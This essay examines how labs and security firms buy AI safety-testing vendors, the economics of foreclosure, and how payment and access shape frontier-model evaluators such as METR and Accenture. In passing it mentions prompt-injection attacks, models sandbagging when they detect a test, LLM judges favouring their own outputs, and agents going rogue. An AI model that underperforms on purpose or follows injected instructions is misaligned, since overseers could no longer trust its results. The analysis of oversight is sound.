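Buyers argue that an acquisition gives a small vendor reach and money it could not have found alone. According to Whiting, Lopatecki said in the Arize announcement that joining Dynatrace would let the company take its mission "much further" by bringing AI evaluation and software monitoring into one system. Customers could then see the quality of an agent's answers alongside the performance of the systems underneath it. If the bank's agent suddenly gives bad answers, for instance, the cause might be the model or a slow database that returned nothing, and it can be hard to tell which with separate tools.

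These acquisitions can help customers. A startup with a year's cash may run out of money and stop updating its guardrail, and a profitable owner removes that danger. Small customers gain the most from bundling, since they often can't afford to vet a specialist vendor. For a company that had no filter, even a mediocre one included with its existing security software is an improvement.

But most of the evidence is what executives said on the day they announced a deal, when they are least likely to mention drawbacks. A better test will be whether customers can still buy the product separately in two years, and whether it still catches new attacks. Forrester warned that integration takes time, but expected these acquisitions to go more smoothly than most because the startups are small and have few products.

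A security platform at least has good reasons to keep selling the tools it acquires. CrowdStrike earns more each time another company adopts Fiddler's software, and it has no frontier model of its own to favour. Fiddler supports agent-building tools from several suppliers, including Amazon and Google, and CrowdStrike would lose customers if it dropped that support. The more likely problem is that a bank that uses a rival's security software will have to buy part of CrowdStrike's platform to get the latest version of Fiddler.

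Dreadnode's acquisition raises a different issue, a potential conflict of interest. As an independent company, Dreadnode could tell a customer that a guardrail had failed without having a replacement to sell, but its new owner, CrowdStrike, sells guardrails. Falcon Guardian will use Dreadnode's results to recommend improvements, some of which will presumably be CrowdStrike products. A customer that wants to know whether CrowdStrike's own filter works should have another company run the test attacks.

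### From a product to an in-house tool

Application companies have less reason to keep selling what they buy. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms and companies' legal departments, bought Guardrails AI in September 2026. Guardrails had built a free framework that developers use to find and control unwanted behaviour in AI agents. It had also built Snowglobe, which tests an agent on simulated users before real people use it. According to Harvey (2026), developers download the framework more than 250,000 times a month.

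Harvey could easily afford the purchase. Stanciuc (2026), in *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*, put its annual recurring revenue at more than $400 million and its customers at more than 3,000 organisations. Guardrails' software was a general-purpose tool, though, and many of the developers who relied on it probably worked outside law.

Harvey gave good reasons for the deal. Its agents now spend hours or days on a piece of legal work, and an error is expensive if nobody notices it until the client has the document. Winston Weinberg, Harvey's chief executive, said every firm asks how Harvey knows what an agent will do, and that Guardrails' know-how would go "underneath every agent we ship". Guardrails' founders and their team are joining Harvey's product and engineering staff and starting on its projects immediately.

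Harvey said nothing in its announcement about Guardrails' outside customers, including whether their contracts would continue or whether Snowglobe would stay on sale. Users of Guardrails' framework have some protection because its code is open. Snowglobe's customers have more to worry about, particularly any that compete with Harvey, because Harvey gains nothing when a rival's legal agent becomes more reliable.

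Harvey's clients also lose a potential independent tester, even if Harvey's agents improve. Before the deal, a law firm could have asked Harvey to have Guardrails, then a third party, test an agent and share the results. The people who would run that test now work for the company that sells the agent. Harvey has also begun to adapt its own model for legal work, so they may end up testing a model their colleagues trained. They will see far more of the system than an outsider would and may well find more faults, but a client has no independent reason to believe their report.

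Beacon Software bought Haize Labs eight days after the Harvey deal. Beacon is a Toronto holding company that buys roughly one small software firm a week and rebuilds it with AI (Dina, 2026, *Beacon raises $225M for its 'anti-PE' AI roll-up*). By September it owned 45 firms, which together served more than 22,000 businesses and institutions, including campgrounds and construction companies. Haize sold red-teaming, guardrails, evaluation and monitoring. Its earlier customers included Air Canada, Deloitte, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Beacon buys New York's Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* (Nichols, 2026).

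The Haize team is now Beacon's applied research group. Leonard Tang, who ran Haize, will lead work on the AI system that Beacon installs across its companies. Dina (2026) reports in *'No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500'* that Tang explained the move by saying that "the Fortune 500 will have no shortage of AI", and that the harder problem was making it useful for the rest of the economy. Haize had already run a free programme for small businesses, so its interest in them predates the move. A family restaurant that depends on one of Beacon's companies may get much safer software than it would have bought for itself.

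Nichols named Haize's large customers but reported no plan for them. By contrast, Beacon Software had promised in an earlier announcement, in April 2026, that "existing customer contracts, support channels, and service levels remain unchanged". The difference probably arose because Beacon wanted Haize for its engineers, whereas an old software firm is valuable for its loyal customers. Beacon may have made private arrangements with Haize's customers, and some contracts may have months to run. But work on Deloitte's agents would take engineers' time away from Beacon's own 45 companies.

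If Haize stops taking outside work, a bank that used its guardrail can go to many other vendors, but OpenAI and Anthropic have far fewer alternatives. Even if Beacon lets the Haize team test for the labs again, the team will be less independent than before because Beacon now works with OpenAI on a programme to train 500,000 workers at small businesses.

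## What can a frontier lab do with a tool it owns?

Unlike CrowdStrike, a frontier lab sells its own models and earns far more from them than it could from a testing tool. A lab that buys a vendor may therefore profit from making the tool worse for people who use a rival's model, even if some of them stop paying for the tool.

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, announced in March 2026, is the best case to watch. Promptfoo's software tests models from many labs, including OpenAI's main competitors, and a lot of developers depend on it.

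### Promptfoo

Promptfoo's software automates red-teaming. When an attack on a customer's AI application succeeds, the software analyzes why and tries variations, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. Developers also use it to run ordinary evaluations and compare models side by side. Ian Webster wrote the first version on nights and weekends while leading an engineering team at the chat company Discord, then founded Promptfoo with Michael D'Angelo in 2024.

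Webster and D'Angelo report in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that, by the time of the deal, more than 350,000 developers had used the software and 130,000 were using it each month. They say its users included teams at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies. Most of those teams probably used the free version, since The Next Web reports that just over 30 Fortune 500 companies were running Promptfoo's business platform in mid-2025. The company had 23 staff and had raised about $23.4 million.

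Estimates of Promptfoo's last valuation differ. Kovacs, in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*, gives $86 million after a funding round in July 2025, while Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) gives $119 million. Both credit the data firm PitchBook. OpenAI did not disclose what it paid.

OpenAI (2026) announced plans to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, the platform it had launched a month earlier for companies to build and run AI agents. Frontier would then test agents for prompt injection, data leaks and misuse of tools, and keep records of the tests for auditors. OpenAI also promised to keep building Promptfoo's open-source project. Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep serving customers and supporting "a diverse range of providers and models".

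The deal has almost certainly closed, although neither company seems to have announced its completion. By April 2026, Promptfoo's project page described it as "now part of OpenAI". In June, OpenAI (2026) began winding down Evals, its own evaluation product, and recommended Promptfoo to its users. They have to recreate their tests by hand, but the result is a file they can keep with their own code and run on their own machines. That makes it easier to try the same tests on another lab's model, which a lab trying to lock in its customers would avoid.

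### What happened to other tools' customers

Statsig sells software that shows a new feature to some of a company's users and measures the effect before everyone gets it. This is related to safety tooling but isn't safety tooling itself. The deal still helps show how long a lab's promises last. When OpenAI agreed to buy the company in September 2025, it announced in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* that Statsig would "continue operating independently and serving its customer base". Statsig also told its customers not to worry.

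Eight months later, OpenAI handed Statsig's brand and customers to Amplitude, a competitor, as Skates announced in *Amplitude and Statsig Partnership*. OpenAI kept the engineers and still uses the technology internally. Alex Atzberger, who runs Optimizely, a rival firm that wants those customers, called the result "a race car without a driver" in MarTech's *Amplitude and Statsig deal raises questions for customers* and predicted that support would disappear. So far, that prediction looks too pessimistic. Yu's *Statsig + Amplitude*, published six weeks after the handover, describes a team of about 50 Amplitude staff who maintain the product and help its users. But many customers had chosen Statsig because its original engineers improved it quickly, and those engineers now work only for OpenAI.

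The customers can't have been the main reason for the purchase. OpenAI paid $1.1 billion, according to MarTech, and the contracts that moved to Amplitude bring in about $16 million a year, according to MarketBeat's *Amplitude Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*. The price was nearly 70 times that revenue. (Some customers may have left before the handover, so Statsig's revenue was perhaps higher when OpenAI bought it.)

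neptune.ai, a Polish company, made software that researchers use to follow a model's progress during training. OpenAI had used it for more than a year before agreeing in December 2025 to buy the company with shares. The reported price was under $400 million, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025) explained that OpenAI would keep the tools for its own use. Neptune (2025) stopped taking new customers immediately and gave most existing ones three months to leave. It offered refunds for unused time and published guides for moving to seven other products. In March 2026 it switched the service off and permanently deleted all the data still on it, as Neptune's *Service shutdown overview* confirms. Customers who ran the software on their own servers had to negotiate terms one by one.

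Humanloop's customers had even less time. The company helped businesses test and compare language models, and its customers included financial firms and healthcare providers, according to City AM's *US giant Anthropic poaches British AI firm founders in OpenAI rivalry*. In July 2025 it told them it would close because it had entered "a process to be acquired". It announced this publicly on 13 August, and Humanloop (2025) set the shutdown for 8 September, less than four weeks later. Customers who hadn't exported their data by then lost it.

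Humanloop called the deal "our acquisition", while Anthropic told reporters that it had hired the team but had not bought the company or its intellectual property. Customers lost the product either way, though the difference may matter to a competition authority.

Anthropic's purchase of Opaque Systems in October 2026 seems to be heading in the same direction. An earlier funding announcement, Intel Capital's *OPAQUE Raises $24M Series B at $300M Valuation*, lists Anthropic among Opaque's customers and partners, along with ServiceNow and Accenture. LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026) reports that Anthropic will absorb Opaque's technology and staff. *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security news site, reports that Opaque is moving to close its business, although its open-source work continues.

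Several customers pulled back from Scale AI after Meta bought a stake in it. Scale mostly supplies labs with hand-labelled training data, but it also evaluates models, and in early 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose it as its first approved outside evaluator. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a non-voting 49% stake and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI lab. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties after intending to spend about $200 million with it that year, and that Microsoft and xAI were also pulling back. OpenAI confirmed to Bloomberg that it was phasing Scale out, though it had started before Meta invested. A month later Scale cut about 14% of its staff, which its new chief executive blamed on expanding too fast.

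### Withdrawal and slower support

A lab that owns a tool could stop supplying it to outsiders, support rival models late or badly, learn about rivals from their tests, or test its own models less strictly.

There is plenty of evidence that labs withdraw tools they own. Neptune and Humanloop stopped serving any outside customers, and Opaque is apparently about to do the same. The labs' motives are less clear.

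The labs probably wanted the engineers and, in Neptune's case, the software, rather than business from a rival, because the closures shut out every customer, including those who ran the buyer's own models. Neptune quoted OpenAI's plan to integrate the tools "deep into our training stack", and a lab with that plan has little reason to support other companies that use them.

Promptfoo is in a better position because OpenAI wants to sell Promptfoo's technology as part of Frontier, but its users are still relying on a promise much like the one OpenAI made about Statsig. Neptune and Humanloop at least told their customers from the start that their services would end.

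OpenAI has a motive to make Promptfoo slower to support rivals' models, but there is no evidence that it has done so. As of April 2026, Promptfoo still advertised comparisons between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and compatibility with any lab's API. Support for rivals' models could still lag without anyone intending it. If Promptfoo's staff can see OpenAI's models before release, they can have tests ready on launch day, but they will get a rival's model when everyone else does. A bank that wants to compare two new models before signing a contract might not wait three weeks for tests of the rival's model.

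Because Promptfoo's code is public, an outsider could check this fairly easily by comparing how long after release Promptfoo supported each lab's models, before and after March 2026. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Rival labs can also cause the gap themselves. In August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a popular coding tool, because SpaceX, which owns OpenAI's competitor xAI, had bought it. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed a shutoff date of 12 November and ruled out giving Cursor any new models before then. OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not trust Elon Musk's companies to obey its terms of service, and its contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. In 2025 Anthropic had similarly cut most of the coding tool Windsurf's direct access to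 Claude amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

A tool that works with every lab's models may stop doing so once one lab owns it, even if the new owner keeps its word. Promptfoo is less exposed to this risk than Cursor because its users connect to each model with their own accounts. Anthropic would have to cut off its own customers to block Promptfoo's access to Claude.

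### Rivals' secrets and softer tests

A red-teaming tool produces a list of ways to break a customer's AI system. If the system runs on a rival's model, the tool's owner could learn where that model is weak and use that knowledge in a sales pitch or to train its own models.

Customers' departure from Scale is the best evidence that labs take this risk seriously. According to Reuters, customers had shared confidential data and prototype products with Scale, and some feared that Meta would learn their research plans. No public evidence shows that Meta saw any of this material, and Scale said it would protect customers' data. But Google wasn't willing to rely on that promise, even though Meta held only a minority stake with no voting rights.

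The other deals offer more reassurance. Neptune promised not to transfer any customer content or personal information to OpenAI, and then deleted what was left. Promptfoo states that evaluations run entirely on the user's own machine, so a developer who runs them with the free software shares little data with OpenAI. The business platform is more of a concern because it records and analyses successful attacks. OpenAI's access to those records would depend on where the customer runs the platform and on the contract. This presumably matters to Anthropic and Google, where teams have used Promptfoo, according to The Next Web.

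Nobody has shown that a lab bought a testing tool and then softened its tests of the lab's own models, but it would not be hard to do. A lab could remove the attacks its model handles badly from the default set, and most users would never notice. It could also use its own model to grade the answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models gave their own writing higher marks than other text that human readers considered equally good. A tool could therefore favour its owner's models even if its developers were trying to be fair.

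The simplest defence is to have language-model judges from two labs score the same transcripts and see whether the ranking changes. OpenAI itself advises users who move to Promptfoo to check any such judge before relying on it. Outsiders can also compare the default attacks in Promptfoo's public code from one month to the next, though they can't do this for tests inside a closed platform such as Frontier.

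### When withholding a tool pays

Economists call it foreclosure when a company denies its rivals an input they need or supplies it to them on worse terms. Foreclosure is profitable if the company gains more profit from weakening its rivals than it loses by selling them less.

To use invented numbers, suppose a lab owns a testing tool, and 1,000 companies that use rival models pay for it. The lab makes a profit of $10,000 a year on the tool from each company, so cutting them all off would cost $10 million. Call this lost tool profit *m*. If one of these companies switched to the lab's models, the lab would make $500,000 a year from it, so all 1,000 would be worth $500 million. Call that *M*. Finally, *d* is the share of the companies that would change models because they had lost the tool. Withholding the tool pays if

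*d* × *M* > *m*

or, put another way, if *d* is greater than *m* ÷ *M*. Here that is 10 ÷ 500, or 2%. The lab comes out ahead if more than 20 of the 1,000 companies switch. If only 1% switch, it gains $5 million and loses $10 million. If 5% switch, it gains $25 million for the same loss.

The threshold is as low as 2% because models bring in so much more money than tools, but *d* may well be lower still. If a bank has spent months testing a customer-service agent and then loses its testing tool, it would probably buy another tool rather than replace the underlying model. The availability of substitutes therefore matters a lot. Neptune's customers had at least seven alternatives, and the bank could choose from many more guardrail vendors.

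The calculation changes if the lab is subtler, or if people find out:

| What the lab does | Cost to the lab | *M* | Share who must switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraws the tool | $10m | $500m | 2% |
| Supports rival models late, and few customers leave | $1m | $500m | 0.2% |
| Withdraws the tool and loses $20m of other business | $30m | $500m | 6% |

Late support costs the lab very little because most customers keep paying, so the lab needs to win over only a little more than two companies in 1,000. It would persuade fewer companies than withdrawal would, since the tool still works, but it still looks like a better bet for the lab and is much harder to prove.

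But a lab that tampers with a test risks its reputation. OpenAI wants large companies to connect Frontier to their internal systems, and a company that caught it tampering might refuse. The $20 million cost in the table is a guess. The true cost could be far higher for a lab with many business customers, or close to zero if nobody notices the tampering.

For free users, *m* is zero, because the lab gives up no profit by neglecting them. Their protection is that someone could fork the software, which means continuing it independently from a copy of its code. Promptfoo's licence allows this, so if OpenAI dropped support for Claude, someone else could restore it in a fork. OpenAI therefore has less to gain from dropping it.

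### Selling the tool with the model

A lab can also put its safety tools in a package that works only with its own models. OpenAI's Presence, launched in July 2026, gives companies agents that answer customers by voice or chat. It includes guardrails, simulated conversations, evaluation tools and a process for suggesting improvements after launch (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI specifies that Presence uses OpenAI models, so a customer can't use its guardrails with Claude. BBVA, a bank, is exploring Presence for phone support in Mexico.

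Bundling makes foreclosure more tempting because customers who lose a separate tool can easily switch to the lab's package. In the invented example, perhaps only 1% of companies would change models if the lab withdrew its tool. If the lab also offered a finished package and had its own engineers move the companies' tests and policies into it, 3% might accept. The lab's gain would rise from $5 million to $15 million, making it profitable to withhold the tool.

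Customers may also find it harder to leave a lab that owns the tool. A bank using Presence would have its policies, tests and records of past failures in OpenAI's system, and would need to rebuild much of that before it could try a rival's model. OpenAI also uses "generalized insights from every deployment" in its research and product development, which a separate guardrail vendor with no model to train could not do.

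The bank would also be relying on OpenAI to test OpenAI's model. OpenAI reports, for example, that Presence met or beat the benchmarks for human support staff when it answered OpenAI's phone line. That may be true, but OpenAI chose the benchmarks and ran the system.

Presence may still be a good product, and so far OpenAI sells it only to selected companies. OpenAI's other platform, Frontier, is more open, and its published diagram includes agents from other suppliers alongside OpenAI's own. If Promptfoo's tests in Frontier work equally well on those agents, the bank could keep its choice of supplier and still use OpenAI's testing tools.

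### Why a lab might be a good owner

The strongest argument for letting labs buy these tools is that a lab can fix the model. When Promptfoo finds that a hidden instruction in an invoice fools the bank's agent, the bank can add a filter or rewrite the agent's instructions, but OpenAI can train its next model to resist that kind of attack, which helps every company that uses it. Webster and D'Angelo made roughly this case when they promised to build their technology into "the model and infrastructure layers" so that developers would catch weaknesses earlier.

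A lab may also charge less for tests than an independent vendor, which depends on its testing fees. The lab can afford to give tests away because it earns money when a well-tested agent is deployed and uses its model. OpenAI's decision to send its Evals users to a free tool is consistent with this incentive. Free tests may also reach companies that would never have paid for red-teaming.

A lab can also change how much money and staff a tool gets. Promptfoo had raised $23.4 million in total and had 23 people trying to keep up with attacks on models from every major lab. OpenAI can pay for far more staff and computing. But it could just as easily move those 23 people to Frontier full-time, and the founders' promise to maintain the free software doesn't commit OpenAI to any number of engineers.

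Buyouts also encourage people to start safety companies. A founder who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of selling for $300 million has an expected reward of $30 million before investors take their share. If governments stopped labs from buying vendors, that chance would fall, but probably not very far, because labs made only one of the 18 purchases listed earlier and security companies would still be bidding. The effect could be larger for a company like Neptune, whose tool is mainly useful to labs, since few other buyers would pay as much.

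This argument is also weaker when the buyer shuts the product down. The reward may tempt someone to build a replacement, but customers have to manage without the old tool until the new one is ready.

### Killer acquisitions and the kill zone

In a killer acquisition, an established company buys a young rival to shut down its product. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) found evidence of this in the drug industry. In a sample of more than 16,000 drug projects, buyers that already had a similar drug were roughly a quarter less likely to keep developing the one they had bought than buyers that did not. The effect was strongest when the existing drug faced little competition. The paper estimated that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample were killer acquisitions.

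Labs took over the staff of Neptune and Humanloop, and both products disappeared, but neither case clearly matches that of a drug company burying a rival's pill to protect sales of its own. OpenAI had no training tracker on the market for Neptune to threaten, and it wanted to keep using Neptune's software. Humanloop is a closer fit because Anthropic already offered developers a way to test prompts. However, Anthropic says it hired the people who made Humanloop's product without buying the product itself.

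Promptfoo even reverses the pattern. It overlapped with OpenAI's Evals, and OpenAI closed Evals.

The theory fits poorly because safety tools mostly help to sell models. A bank with a good guardrail is more willing to rent a model. The exception is a tool that makes models easy to compare. If the bank can run the same 500 questions on two labs' models in an afternoon, each lab has to work harder to keep the bank's business. A lab might want to weaken Promptfoo's comparison features while improving the rest of the product, and a study that recorded only whether the product survived would miss that change.

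The kill zone is a related idea about startups that nobody buys. Venture capitalists used the phrase for areas so close to a dominant company's business that they didn't want to fund anyone there. *Kill Zone* (Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, 2020) offers an explanation. Switching to a new product takes effort, so if keen early users expect a big platform to buy a startup and add its best features, they may as well wait. The startup then attracts fewer users and is worth less, so investors lose interest. The paper found that in the three years after Facebook or Google made a large purchase of a software company, venture investment in similar startups fell by more than 40% compared with the rest of the software industry, and the number of deals fell by more than 20%.

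Safety tooling doesn't show that pattern yet. Gray Swan and Patronus AI, which both test AI agents, raised their latest rounds after OpenAI announced the Promptfoo deal. But a few months is too short to tell whether the pattern holds, and investors were investing heavily in almost everything connected with AI, so funding might have grown faster without the deal. The original evidence for the pattern is also thin because it rests on a small number of purchases by two companies.

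Facebook was hard to challenge partly because people join a social network to reach the people already on it. A bank's guardrail, by contrast, still works if other banks choose a different one, so a new vendor can start with a few customers and grow.

Early customers do have a reason to hold back, because a lab might take the product away. They have more reason to fear this than to expect, as in the theory, that the lab will later give them the startup's best features. A bank that had four weeks to get its data out of Humanloop will probably ask the next evaluation startup what happens if a lab hires the founders, and the startup may lose the contract if it has no good answer.

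## Who pays the evaluators of frontier models, and who gets access?

A frontier lab can influence an evaluator without buying it, because the lab decides who may test its unreleased models and sometimes pays for the tests.

The evaluators that labs pay are not always the ones that depend on labs for access. METR takes no cash from labs but depends on them for access. Epoch AI has contracts with several labs, though it can do much of its work with public information.

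### How a lab can shape a test

A small nonprofit that wants to test whether a lab's next model could help someone make a pathogen needs the lab to give it access before release. According to the newsletter essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), METR has acknowledged that companies have no legal duty to give outsiders the access such tests need. If the lab doesn't grant it, the nonprofit has to wait for the release, when the lab has already decided that the model is safe enough.

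The lab also chooses which version of the model to provide. The ordinary version will probably refuse most dangerous questions about pathogens, so testing it mainly measures the refusals. To measure the model's knowledge, the nonprofit needs a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, however harmful. By default, OpenAI gives assessors models meant for the public, and it supplies helpful-only versions when it thinks a safety question requires them. It has also let several organisations read a model's raw reasoning, which can show whether the model is deliberately underperforming because it has detected the test.

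Time also matters a lot. If a model gives dangerously good advice in one conversation out of 1,000, an evaluator that can run only 200 conversations before its deadline has an 18% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). With 3,000 conversations, the chance rises to 95%.

Other people will struggle to check the result. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of the AI company Hugging Face, said in October 2026 that repeating a test may require a model's weights, the numbers that define it. Only the lab has those before release. She added that results depend on the harness, the software that lets a model act as an agent, and that a better harness could let a weaker model beat a stronger one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

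The lab's contract also determines what the nonprofit may publish. The result can mislead readers even if nobody lies. For example, a lab could give the nonprofit two days with the ordinary version of its model, then report in its system card that outside experts had found no serious danger.

### Anthropic and Accenture

Embedded evaluation, which gives outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's, is meant to fix much of this. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier lab to adopt it and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not the others did. On 18 September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator.

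Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Its staff will red-team models, test safeguards and assess alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to employees. Someone who tests only the finished model might never learn, for example, that staff had dropped a planned test to meet a deadline.

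Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. That isn't the same as a $1 billion fee, because capacity could include computing and research. But Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that, in the same announcement, Anthropic said the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments, neither of which was available. Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting this, but the conflict of interest remains.

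Accenture's business with Anthropic may be a larger conflict than the fee. The two companies had already formed a joint business group, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were also due to get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in its largest deployment, according to TechInformed. Accenture earns money by helping other companies adopt Claude. If Faculty found something alarming, Accenture would have to explain to those clients why it had recommended the model.

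Accenture's size gives it some protection. Its annual revenue is roughly $70 billion, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.3% of the total. Anthropic would also hesitate to punish such a big customer. Faculty's staff are more exposed, since the partnership could easily become a large part of their work, and Accenture presumably hopes to sell similar assessments to other labs.

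Anthropic's criteria for evaluators, published in October, include expertise, such as an understanding of how tests go wrong, and independence. An evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has tens of thousands of developers using Claude Code, so it's harder for it to argue that it has no operational tie to Anthropic than that it would survive without Anthropic. Accenture also seems to fail the AI Evaluator Forum's stricter condition, which rules out other significant business with the lab.

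### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In October 2026 six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's equipment and with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. According to EconoTimes, however, Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain predefined categories, and Anthropic decides which information falls into them.

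Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how to get pathogen advice out of a model would help people who want to do harm. But Anthropic also wants to protect commercially sensitive facts, such as details of its computing and training. METR may need those facts if it wants to show that AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research.

METR's main protection is the right to tell readers when something important is missing. Under the terms described in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, which seems broader than the predefined categories. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information, so readers could see which conclusions to treat with caution.

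METR's earlier reviews suggest that it is willing to criticise Anthropic. In the first, METR (2025) saw redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage risk and asked for more evidence. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result, and METR found the redactions justified on balance. Outsiders can't tell how much such private exchanges improve or soften a review, but METR was more open about the process in its next two reviews. In March 2026, it assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria and tried to mark the conclusions that relied on non-public evidence (METR, 2026).

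In May METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report, on the risk from AI that automates AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the wording and coarseness of its questions, and noted that in its own research it had found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In its milder November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

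Anthropic gave METR more access five months after the May criticism, so a harsh review doesn't always lead to exclusion. This is the best public evidence against the fear that evaluators must flatter labs to get access, but it covers only one lab and one evaluator. METR is also unusually well known, and a lab that wants the public to trust its safety claims benefits from having a credible critic. A small evaluator with one client might not get the same treatment.

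In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that the arrangement is mostly for show. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees; Anthropic has thousands. By that count, about one in six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices. This creates a new kind of dependence, because METR would have to find them other work if Anthropic ended the arrangement.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Gyges replies that examiners work for the government and that a bank can't send them away. That seems right, since METR can publish what it finds but can't fine Anthropic, stop a release or insist on staying. Gyges also calls the comparison a malicious lie, but offers no evidence about Amodei's motives.

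METR would face another difficulty even if it were perfectly independent. Bank examiners have accounting rules, but labs don't make standardised claims about safety that an outsider could simply confirm or refute, as *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out. Nobody has a settled way of measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore considers talk of "auditing" premature and wants labs to publish more of the evidence itself, so that the science can develop. Anthropic's approach leaves the public relying more on METR's judgment. The two approaches can coexist, but a lab with an embedded evaluator may feel less pressure to publish.

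### What other labs offer

OpenAI's published terms give evaluators less freedom than METR now has at Anthropic. Before approving a publication, OpenAI checks it for factual accuracy as well as for confidential information. This review lets a lab's engineers catch mistakes, but they can also dispute interpretations, and an evaluator that needs their approval may cut a sentence it would rather have kept.

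OpenAI deserves credit for publishing excerpts from its contracts itself. One excerpt makes the contract's terms confidential too, so an evaluator could be unable to explain what it had agreed to. Another ends the confidentiality duty after two years, except for trade secrets, but few people will still care by then how safe the model was.

| Arrangement | Payment | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
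| Accenture at Anthropic | Direct payment from Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | No agreed standard for reporting yet |
| METR at Anthropic | No cash, but free tokens | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No veto; Anthropic decides on redactions |
| Outside assessors at OpenAI | Cash or free use on offer; some decline | Early models, with fewer safeguards where OpenAI agrees | OpenAI reviews and approves |

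Outside advice has changed OpenAI's work in at least one case. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outside groups had the resources to repeat this work, so OpenAI had assessors review its methods over several weeks instead. It changed the experiments in response, recorded which suggestions it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. Readers could therefore see unusually clearly what the assessors had contributed, though OpenAI had chosen them.

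The labs have also accepted similar disclosure terms in a shared exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the four had removed anything important to its conclusions. If all four could accept that statement once, any of them would find it hard to claim that it is impossible in other assessments.

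Confidentiality can hide an evaluator's relationship with a lab as well as the results of its work. METR (2026) restricts knowledge of an unreleased model, including which lab it comes from, to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the model by a codename. METR has little choice, since labs would be foolish to share models with an evaluator that leaked, but outsiders can't always know which lab's goodwill it currently needs.

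### Where the money comes from

METR has gone further than most evaluators to avoid the labs' money. According to its *Why donate?*, METR turns down fees and also refuses donations made by employees of frontier labs or at their direction. Gyges objects that the free tokens METR accepts are the labs' main product and could be worth millions of dollars. METR could use some of its new donations to buy tokens, at least for models already on sale.

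Epoch AI lists its donors and most of its larger contracts, so its finances are easier to analyse. Coefficient Giving has given it about $47.8 million since June 2022, nearly half of it in October 2026. The other listed donations with a stated amount add up to about $2.2 million, so Coefficient provided about 96% of the total. That percentage excludes small donors, a gift of undisclosed size from the foundation Schmidt Sciences, and all of Epoch's contract income.

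Epoch's contracts include model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, a small pilot for Anthropic and several projects for OpenAI. It tries to charge at least as much as an industry consultant, so that donors don't subsidise rich companies, and spends any profit on its mission. It also does paid work for public bodies, including technical advice for the European AI Office. Epoch invests part of its savings in semiconductor and AI stocks, which it sees as a hedge that would pay out when its work matters most. But an organisation that measures AI progress probably shouldn't own shares whose price may react to its findings.

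Much less is public about the income of two other important evaluators, Apollo Research and SecureBio. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, supported both in their early years. Both have also tested models for OpenAI. OpenAI doesn't say which assessors decline payment, so a reader who sees either organisation in a system card can't tell from OpenAI's terms whether it was paid. SecureBio also works with Anthropic.

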